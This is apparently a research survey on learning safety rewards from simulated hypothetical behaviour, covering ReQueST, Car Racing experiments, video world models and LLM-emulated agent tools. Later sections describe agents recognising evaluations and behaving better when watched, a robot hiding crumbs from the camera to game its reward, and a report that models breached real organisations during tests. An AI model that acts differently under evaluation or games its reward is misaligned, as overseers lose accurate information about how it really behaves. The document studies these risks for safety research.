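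It's hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the comparisons themselves, because several other things changed along with the type of answer. The clips were 20 steps long for comparisons and 50 for labels, and the reward models had different sizes and training settings. After a short trial, the researchers also let the agents trained on comparisons plan 15 steps ahead and those trained on labels 25.

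The Car Racing planner was much simpler than the one in the 3D arena. At each decision it considered 15 action sequences, compared with 128 in the arena, and carried out the first four steps of the best one. The 15 included driving straight, turning and braking. Planning is easier in Car Racing because the camera shows the road from above and the next bend is usually in view.

### The price of safety labels

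Asking whether each clip was safe added less than a second per question. DROPJ's time on the grass had reached its minimum after 300 questions. DROPJ differed significantly from DROPe, which uses ordinary comparisons, in time on the grass (p = 0.02) and return (p = 0.006).

DROPJ's return was about 13% lower than DROPe's 2,423. DROPe spent about 63 of the 1,000 steps in an episode off the road, but each of those steps lowered its return by only 1 point, so it must have covered about 249 patches of road. DROPJ, the safer car, covered about 210, which is about 16% less road in the same time. This agrees with the researchers' observation that DROPJ slowed down before bends, while the others often carried on and briefly cut across the grass. The researchers suggest that DROPe would suit a real race and DROPJ a city centre.

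The drop in performance hardly depends on how much weaker the other labels are. The table shows the results with the safety label fixed at 1 and four values of the label for people's other preferences. The last column adds back the points lost on the grass.

| Label for other preferences | Average return | Steps off the road | Patches covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DROPe) | 2,423 | 6.3% | about 249 |
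| 0.9 | 2,034 | 1.1% | about 205 |
| 0.75 (DROPJ) | 2,097 | 0.0% | about 210 |
| 0.6 | 1,986 | 0.2% | about 199 |

Lowering the label from 1 to 0.9 removes most of the driving on the grass but causes nearly all of the loss in return. Lowering it further changes both only a little. The returns for 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6 differ by about 110 points, which is less than the variation between episodes. When a second person answered DROPJ's questions, the agent's return had a spread of 255 points around its average.

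### Several dangers at once

The harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, needs a bigger simulator, which took 42 hours to train on a computing cluster. It also needs more human work. The person drove 60 episodes inside the simulator instead of 10, and answered 1,000 comparisons when the game had only potholes and 1,500 when it also had cars. At the pace of the simple game, 1,500 answers would take about three and a quarter hours.

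In the experiment with potholes only, a car trained with safety labels (1 for preferences about grass or potholes, 0.75 for other preferences) left the road less often and hit fewer potholes than one trained with ordinary comparisons. It also earned a higher return, because potholes slowed the other car down. It still drove well on tracks without potholes, apart from a few steps on the grass.

Adding other cars removed this clear advantage. The agent trained with safety labels and the one trained with ordinary comparisons both earned slightly under 2,000. The one with safety labels hit fewer cars but spent more time on the grass and hit more potholes. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that ordinary preferences already convey some information about safety in this game. A person comparing two safe clips tends to reject the one in which the car is heading for an obstacle, even if the clip ends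 before the car reaches it. Weakening those preferences to 0.75 gives the agent a weaker signal to avoid obstacles before it hits them.

Treating each clip as either safe or unsafe is an important limit of DROPJ, because a 20-step clip can end just before a crash. That clip counts as safe even though the car is already in danger. If the other clip in the pair is also safe, a person's preference for it gets the weaker label. Longer clips might help, as might an instruction to call a clip unsafe when a crash is about to happen. Contractors in the 3D arena had such an instruction.

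The researchers could still shift the balance between dangers by changing the labels. When they lowered the label for grass to 0.98 and left the others at 1, the car hit very few potholes and no other cars, but it drove onto the grass more often to keep its distance from them. When they lowered only the label for cars, the car hit others more often, as expected, and it also hit more potholes, because a collision often pushed it into one.

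They recommend setting the labels carefully when one danger can lead to another, and they hope that standard values for common tasks will emerge. But they chose between settings by running the agents in the game and seeing how often the agents crashed. Someone building a real car would have to make the same choice without seeing those crashes. They also suggest letting an algorithm search for the best labels, but this would take many more trial runs, which would be safe only in a simulator accurate enough to predict accidents.

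### How few recordings are enough

Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 episodes of real driving to train their simulator of the simple game and stopped there because more data no longer noticeably improved its predictions. They then repeated the whole method with simulators trained on 25 and 10 episodes.

With 25 episodes, the agents earned lower returns and spent more time on the grass, but they still drove. The simulator rendered bends poorly but showed whether the car was on the road, which was most of what the reward model needed. Safety labels still reduced the time on the grass. With 10 episodes, performance collapsed because the simulator could no longer support planning.

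If a real episode lasts about as long as one in the simulator, 600 episodes amount to five hours of driving and 25 to about 12 minutes. Both are far fewer than the 15,000 recordings used in the 3D arena, partly because the driving game is simpler, with a flat track, a camera looking down from a fixed height and nothing moving but the car. The result for 25 episodes also comes from a game where any single image shows whether the car has left the road. Learning to detect a danger that depends on how things will move, such as another car pulling out, probably takes many more recordings, and the team did not repeat this test in the harder game.

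The two studies also count accidents differently. Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe states in training for every method that uses a simulator, because the unsafe driving took place inside it. But their recordings of the real game included some deliberate unsafe driving. Rahtz and colleagues counted accidents during recording, and by that rule Kazantzidis and colleagues would not report zero either.

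### A second judge

The second person who answered DROPJ's questions disagreed with the first at a rate far below the error rates the method tolerated in tests with wrong answers. The second person was also about as fast, averaging 8.09 seconds per question compared with 7.88 for the first, so the time estimates don't depend on one unusually quick judge.

However, this person judged clips from the first person's driving and had the same experience, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone else did the driving. A cautious driver who rarely left the road would give the reward model fewer examples of danger, whoever judged the clips.

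### Scale, and who has repeated the work

The two studies are small compared with the claims that people might want to base on them.

| | Rahtz and colleagues | Kazantzidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| World | 3D arena in first person | Car Racing from above |
| Recordings for the simulator | 15,000, by 20 contractors | 600, by the researchers |
| People who judged clips | one contractor per round | one, and a second as a check |
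| Judgements | 700 sketches | 500 comparisons |
| Test | 100 episodes per run | 10 episodes per model |

Apart from the check, the Southampton results seem to come from one person's answers. Each model's score is an average over ten episodes on random tracks, which shows how an agent copes with different tracks but not how much the result would change with a new reward model trained on new answers. The model reported for each method is the one that performed best in the game, which inflates every method's results a little and may inflate some more than others.

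Kazantzidis and colleagues write in their conference abstract that driving in the simulator significantly improves performance. In the abstract of the extended version, they write only that it can improve performance. Both abstracts describe a significant reduction in computing time.

No agent in either study controlled a physical machine. Rahtz and colleagues leave the question of what would go wrong in a robotics task to later work. The Southampton team proposes a laboratory robot that navigates a room as a next step. They suggest that people could steer it in the simulator with the same joystick they would use for the real robot, and could use hand-tracking devices for a robot arm. These ideas are plausible, but the team hasn't tried them.

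No independent team seems to have repeated either study or tested either method on a robot. The closest thing to a replication is the Southampton version of ReQueST, in which people other than its inventors got it to work with a real person, though less well than the alternatives. MoP-RL, the method in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, is a different algorithm, so it doesn't test ReQueST.

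Repeating the Southampton study would take fairly little work. ilkaza's public code page, *DROPJ*, includes the program for collecting answers and links to the recordings and the trained models, so another team would not need to build a simulator. Twenty people could each answer the same 500 questions in a little over an hour, or about 22 hours in total. Training one agent on each person's answers would show how much an agent's safety depends on who judged the clips.

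## Video world models and simulated tools for language agents

Both teams that tested the approach with people used small simulators, each of a single game or arena. Rahtz and colleagues wrote in 2022 that some tasks would need more faithful simulators than theirs, and they expected progress in image generation to supply them. Companies have since trained video generators on web-scale footage. Researchers have turned some of these into video world models, learned simulators that work with real camera images.

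Video world models now have much better picture quality and breadth. A model can show a real robot's table from several cameras at once, and one model can serve many tasks, whereas each version of the 3D arena needed its own simulator. Physical accuracy has improved less, and researchers have so far used these models more to test robots than to teach them what people want.

### Testing robots in generated video

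*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind adapted its Veo 2 video generator by training it further on recordings of robots handling objects. Given images from four cameras and a series of robot poses, the adapted model generates what the cameras would show next. The policy that controls the two-armed robot is a neural network that turns images and a written instruction into movements. During a test, the policy receives only generated images. It outputs the next movements, the video model generates the result, and this repeats for eight seconds.

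Real tests of dangerous situations could hurt someone or break the robot, so the team produces the hazardous scenes artificially:

1. They create pairs of a request and an image of the robot's table that includes something dangerous.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can also read images, discards unsuitable pairs. A pair stays only if it contains a hazard (a sharp knife, for example), if nobody could judge the safe course from the request or the image alone, and if something is ambiguous, such as which bottle to pick up or where to put it down.
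3. A second version of Veo generates the views from the other three cameras.
4. The policy acts in the generated scene, and people judge the video.

The team left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a filter could refuse those without any simulation. In one remaining scene, the request was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop without moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

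They also ran more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of the policy on five tasks to test how well the simulator predicts a robot's success rate. In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. They then edited the scenes and made the same changes in the real world. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that stray toys on the table would lower the success rate least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these conditions was 0.86, although it comes from only a handful of points.

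The ranking score is the average, over all conditions, of the largest real difference in success rate between each condition and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it. If the simulator swapped two policies with real success rates of 60% and 50%, each would contribute a difference of 0.1. The score for the edited scenes was 0.06.

The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones throughout, so the simulator can help a developer choose the better of two policies but not judge whether that policy is good enough. The match with real trials also applies only to task success. For unsafe behaviour, the team gives examples but no rates, so it is unknown how often the simulator would show a robot behaving safely in a scene where the real one would not.

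The physical errors mostly involve contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one. The team also says that generating coherent videos of a minute or more is an unsolved problem.

Like ReQueST, this system has a simulator, a deliberate way of choosing scenes and human judges, but it uses their judgements to grade the robot rather than to train a reward model.

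### Searching a video model for failures

An ordinary run of a video model shows only one of many possible futures. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from high above a table, the beans may spill, but a single video could easily show the harmless outcome. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for the harmful outcome.

They use diffusion models. Once the starting images and the robot's actions are fixed, the initial random noise determines the video, so the search adjusts that noise. ReQueST's search mainly looks for a dangerous thing to do, while this one looks for the worst plausible result of a given action. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, reads a description of the failure and judges whether the video matches it. The search maximises

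ln p(yes) − ln p(no),

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. The score is 0 when the model is undecided and about 2.2 when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9.

Like ReQueST, the method needs a realism term, in this case to keep the noise similar to the noise the video model was trained on. One part of the term keeps the length of the noise vector close to √D, where D is the number of values in the vector. For the driving model, D is 921,600, so random noise almost always has a length close to 960. A plain likelihood penalty would pull the noise towards a vector of zeros, which is the single most probable point, but random samples are almost never close to it. Other parts of the term penalise regular patterns in the noise.

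The researchers tested the method on 100 recorded failures of a robot arm. They gave the video model the starting images and the actions, and people judged whether the generated video showed the task failing. Random generation showed the failure in 54% of cases and the search in 94%. Since every case was a real failure, this test didn't measure how often the search would generate a false failure after a sound action. The researchers checked that in a much simpler simulation of a car whose steering sometimes reverses, where they could calculate which runs might end badly. There the search rarely produced false alarms, but without the realism term it often generated failures that could not happen.

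They then used the search to improve a policy. Of the 40 successful demonstrations per task, they gave those that could have failed according to the search a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. Training on the weighted demonstrations raised the policy's success rate from 39% to 71%. However, the simulator's training recordings included failed attempts, so it had learned about failure from real examples.

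In a second experiment, the team trained one version of a driving model on footage of collisions, and the search could make it show a crash. The original version had not trained on collisions and could not show one even with the search. A large video model therefore has the same gap as a small simulator. Rahtz and colleagues avoided this gap by having people give low ratings to the visible approach to a danger. *FailureGen* (2026) describes another method, which takes the robot's motion from a recorded failure and generates the same failure in a new scene. This produces more examples of failures already recorded, but the paper acknowledges that rare ones remain hard to cover.

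Current video models take several minutes to generate one result, and the search needs ten rounds for the robot arm and twenty for driving, so one query could easily take half an hour. A ReQueST query in Car Racing takes a little over three minutes. People judged the results of the search, but as in the Veo study, nobody trained a reward model on their answers.

### How often the videos are physically wrong

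People can give useful judgements about danger only if the video shows what would really happen. In *Physion-Eval*, Du, Zou and colleagues (2026) had experts examine videos from five leading generators, each modelled on a real recording of a clear physical process. The experts found at least one visible error in 83.3% of the videos shown from outside the action and in 93.5% of those shown from a first-person view. A robot or a car sees the world in first person, so the higher figure is more relevant. But the scenes were chosen because physics matters in them, and one error anywhere in a video was enough to count, so many of the errors may not affect a judgement about safety.

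*PhyGround* (2026) includes examples of generated videos in which materials respond wrongly, such as glass that does not shatter. If a video showed a robot dropping a glass that stayed whole, a careful judge would label the clip harmless, and the reward model would learn that dropping glasses is acceptable.

Software is not yet good at spotting such errors. According to *Principia* (2026), most vision-language models do little better than chance at telling physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones, and the best reaches 67%. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), which benchmarks eight video generators on 40 tasks, cites a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in a video but only 64.6% of questions about the physics.

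Robot simulators also make systematic errors. Recordings of robots consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them may show an object rising with the gripper even when the gripper has missed it. The Veo simulator instead underestimated its robots' performance on average, so developers can't tell whether a simulator is too optimistic or too cautious without checking it against real trials.

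### Reward models trained on generated video

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on human judgements of generated robot video to correct optimistic errors in video models. The researchers altered recorded movements so that some grasps would miss, and had several video models generate the results. People marked defects in the robot, the objects and the contact between them, such as an object hanging unsupported in the air. The resulting dataset covers about 44,900 videos. A vision-language model learned to predict the probability p of each kind of defect, and the reward for a video is −p. The researchers then trained their own video model on this reward by reinforcement learning.

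Training reduced the number of videos with a contact error from 77 to 10 on 160 altered movements. The best rival model had errors in 12, so the training mostly repaired a weakness of the starting model. The reward model agreed with people about contact errors in 83% of new clips. It works from images alone, and the team warns that it may reward a video that looks right but is physically wrong, for instance when something blocks the view.

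Like ReQueST, this uses a simulator, deliberately altered behaviour, human judges and a trained reward model. But the people judged whether something could happen, not whether they wanted it to, so the reward improves the simulator and gives the robot no information about what to avoid. In RENEW, people answer the same kind of question about small puzzles. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) also trains a reward model to improve a robot simulator, but its judgements come from AI models that can interpret video.

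When researchers do train the robot itself inside generated video, software usually judges the results. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists several ways to get a reward without a person, including scoring the frames with a vision-language model and using the video model's own estimate of how likely the video is. *WorldGym* (2025) shows GPT-4o a sample of frames and asks whether the robot completed the task. *World-Gymnast* (2026) also uses GPT-4o this way to train robots by reinforcement learning, and tells it in the prompt that the video may contain errors.

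This judge gives 1 if the robot did what the instruction said and 0 otherwise. A robot that finished the task but struck someone's hand on the way would score 1, because the score does not measure danger. If the video wrongly shows an object rising after a missed grasp, the judge may well reward the miss too.

In *WAtcher* (2026), a robot's model generates a video of the likely result before each short series of movements, and a small learned network called Safe-Guard scores the risk. Safe-Guard is in effect a reward model for safety, applied to behaviour that has not happened yet. If the risk is high, the robot retreats. This cut the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8% on the tasks used in training, without lowering the success rate.

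But it did not learn from hypothetical behaviour. Its roughly 25,000 training examples came from altered demonstrations that robots carried out, mostly in ordinary physics simulators and partly on a real machine. The labels came from recorded events, such as a collision or an object losing its support, so they are accurate and need no human judge. However, a robot had to cause the hazards, which is acceptable in software or on a test bench but impossible for the dangers that ReQueST is meant for.

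Large video models are also hard to use for planning. The planner that Rahtz and colleagues used simulated 2,304 clips for one 15-second episode. At three minutes per clip, that would take about 115 hours on one machine. *WAtcher* describes a model that generates its previews in only two steps of noise removal, which makes a quick check before each action more practical. Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that video generators model too many details to plan well, and that a simulator should predict a compressed summary of the scene. Training even that kind of model can take enormous amounts of data. They mention V-JEPA 2, which trained on over a million hours of video and still needed recordings of robots afterwards.

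### Language models in the role of tools

A language agent is a program in which a language model carries out requests by calling tools, for example to search a database, send an e-mail or delete a file. It can do serious damage without taking any physical action. Another language model can generate hypothetical behaviour for the agent by writing the tools' replies.

*PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, uses a language model to simulate tools. For each tool call, the model receives the task, the user's request, the most recent calls, a description of the tool and the details of the call. It writes a short reply in the form the tool would use, such as a status message, and the agent continues as if the tool had run. ToolEmu, an early system of this kind, dates from 2023. According to *CM2* (2026), it showed that simulated tools can reveal risky behaviour without anyone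 having to build the real ones.

A live test environment runs real software on machines that should be isolated from everything else, so if an agent deletes a file, a later search will not find it. An emulated tool only generates text that describes the file as deleted, and its next reply may contradict this. However, a developer can emulate any tool, including a bank's payment system or the controls of a power station, by describing it in a paragraph, and the agent's calls have no effect outside the simulation. In July 2026, the news agency Anadolu reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The breaches could not have happened if all of the models' tools had been emulated.

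The weakness of emulation is that a language model decides what happens. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) shows that reasoning models can produce realistic replies without access to the real environment if they are given tool descriptions, the history and an example run, but those replies may still be wrong. *EnvSimBench* (2026) therefore tests language models against environments that run as ordinary programs, so that the correct next state is known. The aim is to avoid what the paper calls circular validation, in which language models supply the labels that other language models must match.

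Several systems now train agents on emulated runs. The best example is TRUSTEE, from *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026). Without human involvement, one language model sets the tasks, simulates the user and the tools, and judges the finished runs, and the agent trains on these judgements. The method adjusts task difficulty to the agent's current level. *CM2* describes training on simulated tools with rewards from checklists, and includes artificial edge cases to make the agent more robust.

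This training is meant to teach skill with tools, not safety. The same method could teach an agent to avoid harm if the judge scored harm, but a model that plays every role can't correct its own mistakes. If it wrongly treats a command as reversible, it will write a simulated reply in which the command does no damage, and then approve the run. A human judge with technical knowledge, or a second model that does not share the error, could catch this.

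### Which parts of the ReQueST loop each system has

All of these systems have a simulator. They differ in what produces the behaviour, who judges it and whether the judgements train a reward model.

| System | Simulator | What produces the behaviour | Judge | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST, as Rahtz and colleagues ran it | Small network, one per arena | Random actions, then a search for high and low predicted reward | People | Yes |
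| Choromanski and colleagues | Veo 2, adapted to robots | The robot's policy, in scenes selected for hazards | People | No |
| Seo and colleagues | Video models of robots and driving | A search for a failure described in words | A vision-language model, with people checking the robot results | No |
| *DreamTrue* | Video model of robots | Altered recordings of movements | People | Yes, but it scores the simulator |
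| *World-Gymnast* | Video model of robots | The policy in training | GPT-4o | No |
| *WAtcher* | Video model of robots | Altered demonstrations, carried out | Recorded physical events | Yes, it scores risk |
| *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* | Language model | The agent in training, on tasks of adjusted difficulty | The same language model | No |

Only the oldest system in the table trains an agent's reward model on people's judgements of simulated behaviour. The newer systems have far better simulators, and adding this training to the Veo study looks like a small step, since people already watch and score the clips. The main obstacles are probably the cost of generating video and the number of clips people would have to judge, which nobody has measured for a model of this size.

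### Evaluation awareness

A language agent in an emulated test may recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This difficulty did not arise in Car Racing because ReQueST uses a search to choose the actions in each clip, and the agent is not involved until the reward model is ready. In an emulated test, the language agent chooses the actions itself. If it recognises the test, it may behave better than it otherwise would, and the judges then never see the behaviour they need to mark down. It may also behave worse because its actions have no consequences in a simulation, and the judges then spend their time on behaviour that would not occur in real use.

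In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell evaluations from ordinary use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured a model's performance. The model's score for that record is the share of its answers that point to an evaluation.

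The researchers summarise the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, with ties counted as half. A model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family had the highest value, so later models may well do better. An earlier study they cite found values of up to 0.95 for records of agents using tools, the kind of record that emulated tests produce.

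These figures estimate what the models can do when asked directly. They don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. They also assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Other studies give some evidence about behaviour. In some models, safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to this awareness.

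To make a test less recognisable, a tester can take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one, much as ReQueST starts clips from a real recorded frame. But the earlier replies keep the style of whichever model wrote them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that this style affects how test-like a record seems, even after they replaced the last nine messages.

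Another way is to return to ReQueST's division of labour and have a search or a person write the risky actions into the record, so that the judges see them whether or not the agent would have chosen them. This would protect the reward model's training data, but the agent could still learn to avoid the marked behaviour only when a situation looks like a simulation.

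## What people can and cannot judge in hypothetical behaviour

Whether a search, a person or the agent itself produces the clips, the method works only if the people who watch them can recognise danger. Rahtz and colleagues put this assumption in a fairly weak form. People don't have to pick out the unsafe states exactly, as long as they can recognise some larger set of states that surrounds them. If U is the set of unsafe states and L is the set that people mark as dangerous, the method needs two things:

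- Every state in U is also in L.
- The agent can do its task without entering L.

A cliff edge in a large arena meets both conditions, because people can mark a strip of floor beside the edge and the apples are elsewhere. In a small arena the conditions can conflict, because a strip marked around the red blocks may cover the path to the button.

Rahtz and colleagues think the assumption is probably reasonable for tasks of current practical interest. Blurred images and disagreements between labellers can make individual labels unreliable, but the problem is more serious when people see a clip clearly, agree about it and are still wrong.

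### Dangers that arrive without warning

When a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, there is no equivalent of the strip beside the cliff, so recordings of careful behaviour contain nothing for people to rate poorly.

Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording the robot as it drops plastic cups. The simulator has to learn from these recordings that a cup falls when the grippers open, but it doesn't have to predict how porcelain breaks, because the person watching already knows that dropped porcelain breaks. The planner doesn't need warning states either, because when it simulates opening the grippers, the reward model gives the falling cup a low score and the planner picks another course of action.

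The suggestion depends on finding a harmless stand-in that behaves like the dangerous thing. A plastic cup falls much as a porcelain one does, but half a dose of a drug may not show what a double dose would do. Small differences can also mislead people. If glazed porcelain slips through a grip that holds plastic firmly, the simulator will show a secure grip, and people will approve of it.

Even with a perfect simulator, a mistake in carrying out the plan could be impossible to undo. An agent that misjudges its position by a few centimetres inside a marked strip is still on the floor and can correct the error in its next plan, but a robot holding the cup can drop it with one wrong command. If the robot opened its grippers by mistake on 0.1% of steps, it would drop the cup in about 59% of 900-step episodes.

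People can sometimes create a safety margin by marking down something other than the accident itself. For example, they could mark down any clip in which the robot carries the cup more than a few centimetres above a hard surface. The cup rises gradually, so people can see the danger coming. But someone has to think of marking height, and the rule is useless if the job is to put cups on a high shelf.

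Rahtz and colleagues also suggest that the agent may keep to behaviour that people rated highly. However, a reward model that scores images does not inherently score familiar behaviour higher. If no recording shows a cup falling, the simulator may show the cup hovering after the grippers open, and the reward model may score that image as highly as one of the robot holding the cup. The planner would then gain no extra reward by keeping the grippers closed.

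An explicit penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, like the one Pace and colleagues apply to uncertain predictions, would make this much more likely to work. The penalty would suit a robot that repeats one well-recorded routine, but not a robot whose task takes it past a hazard, as in the dangerous-blocks arena.

### Harm that comes after the clip ends

The 3D arena runs at about 60 steps per second, so a 50-step clip shows less than a second of behaviour. That is long enough for people to judge whether someone is too close to an edge, because they know what happens next. When they give a low rating to a clip of someone approaching a cliff, they are predicting what will follow, so the label is only as accurate as their prediction.

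Reddy and colleagues write that users may be unable to judge an agent's behaviour when it manages a public transit system or chooses a sequence of drug treatments. A new timetable may look fine on its first morning but strand passengers weeks later, when the drivers' shifts no longer fit. A drug may lower a patient's blood pressure today but damage the kidneys over a year.

The simplest remedy is to show people a longer clip. If the simulator runs until the harm appears, people can label the harm itself instead of having to predict it. But the simulator's errors grow with the length of the clip.

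The agent must also look far enough ahead to use the label. The planner in the arena looked 100 steps ahead and discounted by 1% per step, so it counted a penalty of 1 on the last step as about 0.37 and ignored any later penalty. Even with a longer plan, a penalty of 1 that was 500 steps away, or about eight seconds, would count as less than 0.007. An agent like this needs a warning on the early states, which again requires a forecast.

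Some forecasts need expertise. A doctor may see that a dose is too high for someone with failing kidneys, which most people couldn't tell from the numbers. Researchers can hire experts to judge the clips, but there are fewer of them and their time costs more. If the experts don't know the long-term effects of a treatment, they can't account for those effects in their labels.

Reddy and colleagues suggest running ReQueST inside a framework that helps people evaluate complex behaviour, and they name recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification. Recursive reward modeling uses the same technique, training an agent on a learned reward, to produce assistants for the person who judges. For drug treatment it might work like this:

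1. People judge narrow jobs that they can check, such as whether a summary of a patient's chart is accurate or whether a reference book confirms that two drugs interact badly.
2. Reward models learn from these judgements, and assistants train on the reward models.
3. A doctor judges simulated treatments with the assistants' help. One assistant condenses a year of readings and another points out interactions.
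4. The doctor's labels train the reward model for the treatment agent, which might later help people judge something harder, such as a hospital's drug policy.

In iterated amplification, a person splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into smaller questions, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so the next round starts with a more capable model. Rahtz and colleagues also mention debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Debate is meant to make false claims easier to spot, because the opposing model tries to expose them.

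All three proposals replace one judgement that a person can't make with several that they can. This helps only if the hard judgement can be split into easier ones and the errors in those don't accumulate. Suppose a label depends on ten smaller answers, each right 95% of the time, and a single wrong answer makes the label wrong. If the errors are independent, the label is right only about 60% of the time. The doctor can do better by noticing when the answers are inconsistent, but that again takes expertise.

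Assistants also can't correct a simulator's errors if it is their only source of information. If a treatment can cause kidney failure but the simulator never shows it, an assistant that accurately summarises the simulated chart will report that the treatment is safe. An assistant that can consult medical records or published trials could catch this kind of error.

Reddy et al. and Rahtz et al. propose these ideas as future work. Their experiments used tasks where an ordinary person can recognise the danger at a glance, so the results don't show how ReQueST would perform when people have help making judgements.

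### Tampering that looks harmless

In the dangerous-blocks arena, the contractors' instructions named the red blocks as the thing to avoid, so the contractors didn't have to work out that moving a block would change the reward. The experiment supports the claim that people can mark tampering when they have been told which object matters, but it doesn't test whether they would discover the tampering themselves.

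Rahtz and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail here in the future, because AI systems may find ways to tamper that are harmful precisely because people can't recognise them. A wider margin doesn't solve this. In the arena, the reward model sees only an image x(s) of each state s. If a safe state s and an unsafe state s′ produce the same image, then

r(x(s)) = r(x(s′)),

whatever label people choose. They can mark both states dangerous or neither.

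People can widen a margin around a danger only if they can locate it. Suppose the arena had no red blocks, and stepping on one particular floor tile changed the reward. If the tile were a different colour, people could mark it and the tiles around it. If it looked like all the others, they would have to mark the whole floor to be certain of including it, and the agent could no longer reach the apples.

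ReQueST's agent gets no reward for moving the blocks apart, but it has a different incentive to tamper because its reward model scores how things look. A robot rewarded for a clean table might sweep the crumbs behind a plant pot, out of the camera's view. If the crumbs were hidden for the whole clip, people would call the table clean, and the reward model would learn that this is good behaviour.

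ReQueST's main defence against reward hacking is to search for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward and show it to people, but this works only if they can see when something is wrong. If bad behaviour looks good in a clip, people will label it as good and reinforce the reward model's mistake.

Rahtz and colleagues say that guarding against such tampering will need better methods for helping people judge complex behaviour. To detect hidden tampering, an assistant would need information missing from the clip, such as footage from a second camera behind the plant pot or a record of the reward signal before and after it passes through the blocks. A simulator trained only on images from the agent's own camera can't supply this information.

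### Imagined choices and real ones

Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to illustrate the value of asking about hypothetical behaviour. A train is about to hit several people, and the conductor can divert it to another track, where it will hit one person. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, would divert it, while a deontologist, who holds that some actions are wrong whatever the outcome, would not.

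Let a be the number of people on the current track and b the number on the other. The two views would then lead to these choices:

| Situation | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the other track (b = 0) | Divert | Divert |
| More people on the other track (b > a) | Stay | Stay |
| Fewer people on the other track, but at least one (a > b > 0) | Divert | Stay |

If training contains only the first two situations, both reward functions fit the labels equally well. ReQueST is designed to get the user's label for the third, which is rare in practice but shows which reward function the user has. The user has almost certainly never faced this situation, so the agent's behaviour would depend on the user's judgement of an imagined case.

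Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people act as they say they would. They brought 192 students into a laboratory one at a time and showed them two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do. In the laboratory, 16% of students did not press the button, while 34% of those who read the description said they would not.

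Participants only partly believed that the laboratory version was real. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they answered 55% on average. Excluding the most sceptical participants did not change the main results.

All the students had also rated solutions to ten written dilemmas. Those who favoured harming one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined version (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no link). In the laboratory, the link was weaker and not statistically significant (1.35). Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

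That conclusion was too strong. The psychologists Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in the other do not show that the groups differ significantly. They tested the difference directly and found it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019), the original researchers accept this and add that their study was far too small for the test. Plunkett and Greene (2019) also question the analysis, though they agree that studying hypothetical judgements can't replace studying real decisions.

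A later preprint, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, reports a closer link between hypothetical and real choices. Its participants decided whether to let two people receive painful electric shocks or to shock a third person instead. Their answers to a set of imagined dilemmas two weeks earlier moderately predicted what they did. When they faced the choice a second time, about a third of them switched, mainly to spread the harm fairly.

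The switching is a problem for reward models like ReQueST's, which score one transition at a time. If it matters who received the last shock, the same action can be right the first time and wrong the second. The model can't represent this unless the state records what happened before.

People's imagined and real choices can also differ when they have something to gain. In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), 20 participants each received £20 and could spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to reduce the shocks given to another person. They could keep whatever was left, multiplied by up to ten. They watched the results on video, not knowing it was prerecorded. A separate group of 26 read a description of the task and said what they would do. Participants who made the real choice kept £12.52 on average, while those who imagined it said they would keep £1.53.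 Of 88 other people asked to predict the result, 74% expected participants to keep less money in the real version. People may therefore be unable to tell which way their own imagined answers are wrong.

### Does the gap matter for judging an agent?

Economists call the gap between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias, and study it mainly in surveys that ask what people would pay for something. The mouse and money experiments compare what people say they would do with what they do. A person labelling a clip instead judges what someone else did.

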